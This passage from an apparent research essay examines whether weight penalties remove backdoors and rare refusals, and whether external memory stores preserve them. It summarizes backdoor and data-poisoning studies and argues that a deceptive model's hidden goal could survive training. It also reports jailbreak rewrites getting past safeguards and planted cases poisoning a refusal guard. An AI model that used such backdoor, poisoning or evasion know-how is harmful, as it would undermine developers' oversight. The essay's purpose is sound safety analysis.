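As β rises from 0 to 1, the trigger examples gradually gain their full influence. With a large λ, a classifier learned the trigger only when β was close to 1, while a less restricted classifier learned it at a much lower value. Some settings gave high accuracy on clean images and little response to the trigger, but fewer did so when the trigger was larger or more visible. This matches the break-even rule, since the trigger examples needed more influence under stronger pressure.

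For deeper networks, Cinà and colleagues varied the size, the training time and the share of altered images, but not the penalty. When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, it worked on 42% of test images in the smaller network and 72% in the larger one after ten passes over the data. When 15% contained it, it worked on 88% and 94%. Accuracy on clean images stayed above 95% in every case, so it did not reveal the backdoor.

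Removing a backdoor after a model has learned it seems to be harder. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) started with a backdoored version of BERT, another small language model. They removed the attention heads (components that move information between words) that mattered least on clean reviews, then trained the model further. With a trigger based on sentence structure, the share of negative reviews labeled positive fell from 41.7% to 31.7%, and accuracy hardly changed. But training with a higher learning rate and no pruning reduced the share to 33.4%, so pruning added little. With triggers based on writing style, the share was about 28% for both the best pruning method and the higher learning rate.

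Simplicity pressure can favor a backdoor if the trigger is the easiest pattern in the data. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) compared nine kinds of backdoor in image networks, and the networks fitted the trigger examples much faster than the clean ones in all nine. A fixed patch in the corner of a photograph is easier to detect than a dog in any position. But RoBERTa had already learned a lot about language, which probably made the sentiment task easier to learn than a new trigger. So the same pressure could remove a backdoor from one model and preserve it in another.

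### Wanted and unwanted exceptions

Cinà and colleagues advise developers to regularize as much as possible while accepting a small drop in accuracy. That advice is risky for a model that must behave correctly in rare cases. In their main tests with simple classifiers, the trigger appeared in 10% of the training examples. A penalty strong enough to keep a model from learning a trigger that common would also keep it from learning a rarer refusal that took as much storage and reduced the training loss as much each time it appeared.

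If a backdoor and a rare refusal each have ten training examples, take 30 bits to store and save 5 bits per example, both disappear under the break-even rule once a bit of the model counts more than 1.67 times as much as a bit saved on the data. They can also look alike inside the model, because each changes the response to an otherwise ordinary request when one detail is present. Weight decay would not distinguish them, just as it would not distinguish valid exceptions from wrong labels.

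*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) tested whether the way a network forgets exceptions can show which ones are errors. The researchers trained a network on one part of a dataset, then on another, and recorded when it began to misclassify examples from the first part. It quickly forgot mislabeled examples from common groups, because the second part contained many similar examples with correct labels. In a synthetic dataset, however, it forgot mislabeled examples from rare groups about as quickly as correctly labeled rare examples. The second part contained so few related examples that training on it did little to correct the wrong labels.

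Unlike a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a model has never used in training saves no bits, so an ideal learner would drop it under any penalty, however small. A refusal with even one training example saves some bits, so a weak penalty could in principle remove unused machinery and keep rare refusals. A hidden goal might survive anyway, because a deceptive model would use it throughout training to decide how to behave well. Only the part that recognizes an opportunity to misbehave would be unused, and it could share weights with ordinary reasoning.

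If safety training never mentioned a danger, no training examples support refusing requests that involve it. Even the weakest simplicity penalty would remove any part of the model used only for those refusals, so the model can decline such requests only by applying a rule it learned from other cases.

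## Storing rare knowledge apart from the penalized weights

A developer could apply simplicity pressure only to the network that holds the general patterns and keep the exceptions in a separate store. Gu and colleagues helped models learn rare facts by changing the training data, whereas this approach changes where the facts are stored. Several language-model designs now include such a store, and one greatly improved recall of rare facts. But nobody has yet combined a store with unusually strong pressure on the rest of the network, so the evidence on whether a store would prevent the losses from that pressure is indirect.

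### Correcting a network by lookup

Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ResMem*, proposed a simple version for classifiers that are too small to memorize their training data:

1. Train a network as usual.
2. For each training example, take the correct answer (1 for the right label and 0 for every other) and subtract the network's probabilities. Store this error along with the network's internal features for the example.
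3. For a new input, find the stored examples with the most similar features. Average their errors, giving closer examples more weight, and add the result to the network's probabilities.

Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a rose and gives "poppy" a probability of 0.6, "rose" 0.3 and everything else 0.1. The closest stored example is a rose on which the network made a similar mistake, with errors of +0.7 for "rose", −0.6 for "poppy" and −0.1 for the rest. The next closest is a poppy, with errors of −0.1 for "rose", +0.2 for "poppy" and −0.1 for the rest. If the two examples have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the average correction is +0.38 for "rose" and −0.28 for "poppy". The scores become 0.68 for "rose" and 0.32 for "poppy", so the answer changes to "rose".

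On CIFAR-100, the lookup raised a small network's accuracy from 56.46% to 59.66%. It corrected 5.89% of the answers but changed another 2.70% from right to wrong. A small language model's next-token accuracy rose from 38.01% to 40.87%, slightly above that of the next larger model without a lookup. Yang and colleagues did not report whether the gains came from rare kinds of example.

They also analyzed a case that resembles simplicity pressure. A linear model has to learn a function whose weights have a norm of 1, but the norm of its own weights cannot exceed L, where L < 1. Its squared error never falls below (1 − L)², or 0.04 for L = 0.8, however much data it gets. With the lookup, the error falls to zero as the data grow, so a store can in principle compensate for a limit on the weights. But it may need an enormous amount of data. With d input features and n examples, the proven bound on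 the part of the error that the lookup has to remove shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d). With ten features, reducing that bound to a tenth would take about ten billion times as many examples.

Lookup also has a weakness with rare cases. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, tested a related method that stores the next token for every position in a body of text. To predict a token, it finds the 1,024 most similar positions and blends their next tokens with the model's own prediction. The method improved prediction on average but made it worse for rare tokens. For example, "FreeBSD", the name of an operating system, occurred six times in the stored text. Where it was the correct next token, the model alone gave it an average probability of 32.0%, and the lookup gave it 2.9%. The usual blend of 75% model and 25% lookup lowers the model's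 32.0% to about 25%.

The right entries were in the store, but the search often missed them. Entries for rare tokens lay farther apart and had unrelated tokens as neighbors. Compressing the store to speed up the search also distorted the rare entries most. Unlike ResMem, the method stores whole answers instead of errors, so the result may not carry over fully. But both rely on the network's features to find the right entry. A network under strong simplicity pressure might no longer represent the details that set a rare case apart, and the lookup would then return entries for common cases.

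### Memory blocks for each topic

Researchers at Apple trained the store together with the model. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025), a small "anchor" model handles every input, and a large memory bank supplies extra neurons that depend on the topic. The researchers sorted 3.2 billion documents into 16 clusters by similarity, split each cluster into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this until they had 65,536 clusters. Each cluster on the levels they chose to use has its own block of neurons. For each document or question, the system finds the matching clusters and adds their blocks to the anchor's feed-forward layers, which seem to hold most of a language model's factual knowledge.

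The separation comes from how often each part trains. Every document updates the anchor, but a block on the third level trains on only about one document in 4,096, and those documents cover similar subjects. Unrelated text therefore cannot overwrite what the block has learned. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, small models lost rare tasks through such overwriting.

The largest gains from memory blocks were on rare facts. The researchers asked models for the atomic numbers of the chemical elements and grouped the elements by how often they appeared in the training data. On the rarest group, about 24 elements, a model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 17% without memory blocks and 83% with them. The blocks added about 10% to the parameters in use.

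A broader comparison used a 410-million-parameter anchor. "Specific knowledge" covers seven tests, including trivia and science questions, and "common knowledge" covers six, mostly reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to. The generic block is as large as the topic blocks but is the same for every input.

| Model | Training tokens | Common knowledge | Specific knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
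| No memory | 1.1 trillion | 52.3% | 40.9% |
| No memory | 2.2 trillion | 53.2% | 41.1% |
| Generic block | 2.2 trillion | 55.5% | 41.8% |
| Topic blocks | 2.2 trillion | 56.1% | 45.9% |

Most of the gain in specific knowledge depended on fetching the right blocks. The anchor with the generic block also did better on common knowledge than the model trained for just as long without memory. Pouransari and colleagues suggest that moving rare facts out of the anchor freed room in it, although the generic block added about 50 million parameters. They leave improving the anchor's reasoning to future work.

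Memory can also be added to a model that has already been trained. When the researchers froze Google's Gemma 3 270M and trained only a memory bank for it, accuracy on atomic numbers rose from 1.7% to 49.2%. A developer might therefore simplify a model first and restore its rare facts afterward. Two other open models lost one to two points on common knowledge after memories were added, possibly because the memories were trained on lower-quality text than the models were.

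Recalling facts stored this way depends on finding the right block. When the researchers made the best-matching sixteenth of the bank unavailable, accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%. A question about an element leads to the right cluster because it names the element, but a question that involves an unusual danger may not name the danger. For example, someone might ask how to make a homemade drain cleaner work faster. If the system fetches the blocks for household chores and the warning about a toxic gas is in a chemistry block, the model will answer without the warning.

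### A lookup table inside the model

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a table built by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that the model reads from at every token. Engram uses the last two or three tokens as a key to fetch stored vectors, so "Princess of Wales" always leads to the same entries. A gate then compares the fetched vectors with the model's current state and suppresses those that do not fit the context. During training, the table had no weight decay and five times the base learning rate. This comes close to exempting a store from the penalty, although the researchers did not test what difference the exemption made.

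They compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, which has many subnetworks ("experts") and uses only a few for each token. To make room for a table of 5.7 billion parameters, they removed 17 of the 72 selectable experts in each layer, so both models had 26.7 billion parameters in total. A third model had a table of 18.5 billion parameters.

| Test | Experts only | Table, same total size | Larger table |
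|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1% | 73.8% | 76.4% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 28.3% | 30.7% | 30.6% |

Reasoning improved more than factual recall. Cheng and colleagues explain that an ordinary model uses its early layers to piece together names and stock phrases, while the table supplies them directly and leaves more layers for other work. The internal features at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without a table.

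The table held much of the factual knowledge. When the researchers switched it off, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. The model had never run without the table, so these figures probably overstate how sharply factual knowledge was separated from other abilities. PopQA scores hardly improved at equal size, so the table seems mainly to have stored facts that the network would otherwise have stored itself.

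A store also cannot replace the network. Prediction was best with 20% to 25% of the spare parameters (those not used for a given token) in the table, and giving the table most of them made prediction worse. Exceptions that depend on details far apart in a request would be a problem too, because no short phrase identifies them. If a warning applies only to a combination of two drugs, and the request names them in different sentences, the network has to connect them.

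### Neurons that collect memorized text

A penalty on the shared weights would do less damage if those weights held little memorized material. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tried to limit memorization in the shared weights during training so that they could delete the memorized text afterward.

Strictly separating memorization from general learning failed. Repeated passages updated only one group of neurons, the memorization neurons, and all other text updated only the rest, the general neurons. The model learned more slowly because the general neurons received no updates from the repeated passages. Deleting the memorization neurons then made its predictions even worse, because the general neurons had come to depend on them.

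In their alternative, every passage trains the shared neurons, which made up 70% of the feed-forward layers' neurons. The remaining 30% are called sinks, and each passage also switches on its own fixed selection of them. General patterns build up in the shared neurons because many passages reinforce them. Details of a single passage fade from the shared neurons between repetitions but last in the sinks, which other passages disturb less often.

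In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The remaining gap means the shared neurons still held some of the memorized text. After the deletion, the models predicted new text about as well as ordinarily trained ones. Ghosal and colleagues measured only prediction loss, so the effect on rare facts and reasoning is unknown.

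Keeping rare knowledge would require keeping the sinks and finding a way to choose among them for a new question, which doesn't come with the label that identifies each passage in training. The method worked less well when half the repetitions in training carried the wrong label.

Weight decay might also work against the separation. Ghosal and colleagues proved for a simplified network that gradient descent, which tends toward solutions with small weights, stores memorized text by reusing general features rather than creating separate ones. In the curvature study, stronger weight decay seemed to help the separation, but those networks had memorized random labels. Ghosal and colleagues likewise found random strings easier to remove than ordinary stories. Refusals are ordinary language, so they may be more like the stories.

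### Storing refusals

Refusals currently seem to depend on the shared network. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weights in two model families and found that the refusal behavior that carried over depended mostly on feed-forward layers, especially layers 8 to 11. A penalty on the shared weights would therefore affect refusals unless a developer moved that behavior elsewhere.

The closest test of a separate store for refusals is a guard that screens requests before they reach the main model. In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a guard from an 8-billion-parameter language model and a memory of written cases. Each case describes a way of disguising harmful requests, the conditions for blocking a request, and similar harmless requests to let through. The guard retrieves the cases most similar to a new request, discards those that do not apply, and then decides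 whether to block the request.

The researchers left out one kind of disguise at a time to see what happens when the store lacks a case. The hardest disguise in both test collections was rewriting a request to be persuasive. In a set of harmful chat requests, 87.2% of the rewritten ones got past the main model's own safeguards. A guard with cases of five other disguises let 46.6% through. After adding cases from the new requests as they arrived, it let 27.0% through, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.5% to 5.4%. For tasks given to an AI agent, the share of harmful tasks the guard let through fell from 73.9% to 34.5%, but its refusals of harmless tasks rose from 5.1% to 17.0%.

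Stored cases can therefore improve a model's refusals without changing its weights. Each case pairs conditions for blocking with conditions for allowing, and when Choi and colleagues removed these pairs, refusals of harmless agent tasks rose from 6.3% to 20.5%.

But the guard lacked exposure to a style of disguise rather than knowledge of a rare danger. It still had all of an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model's knowledge of harm, and a second model selected which requests should become new cases. If neither model can identify a substance as dangerous, no case about it will enter the store. Like the correction for rare languages, a store needs some internal signal of harm. All the tests were in English, and none sorted requests by how rare the danger was.

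Access to stored information can also weaken the refusals that remain in a model's weights. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that letting models retrieve outside documents lowered their refusal rates on all four benchmarks, sometimes to the level of models whose refusals had been deliberately disabled. Instructing the models to behave safely did not fully reverse this. A developer who moved only rare facts into a store might therefore restore a model's knowledge but also make it refuse less often.

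### Where the complexity goes

Moving an exception to a separate store leaves its description about the same length, so an entry that takes 29.9 bits in the network takes about as many in the store. The store can also be far larger than the network it serves. For CIFAR-100, ResMem kept 3.2 million numbers just to describe the training images, while the network had 68,000 parameters. Apple's largest memory bank had 21.1 billion parameters, 15 times as many as its anchor model.

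Storing rare knowledge outside the penalized weights undermines the alignment argument for simplicity pressure, which applies only to the part of the system that the penalty covers. Under the break-even rule, unpenalized storage is worth using for anything that improves the fit even once. It would then keep refusals with a single training example, and backdoors just as readily. Apple's blocks are working neurons that switch on for certain topics, so they could hold a behavior that appears only in certain circumstances, as scheming would require.

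A narrower argument might still work if the store were limited to readable statements. People can inspect and delete the guard's written cases, which they cannot do with billions of learned numbers, but those cases can still change its behavior. When Choi and colleagues planted false cases labeling harmless requests as harmful, so that they made up 20% of the store, the guard's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 32.1%. Giving unvetted cases less weight in the search brought the rate back to 10.8%. This protection relied on checking where the cases came from, and a simplicity penalty on the network would not have affected them.
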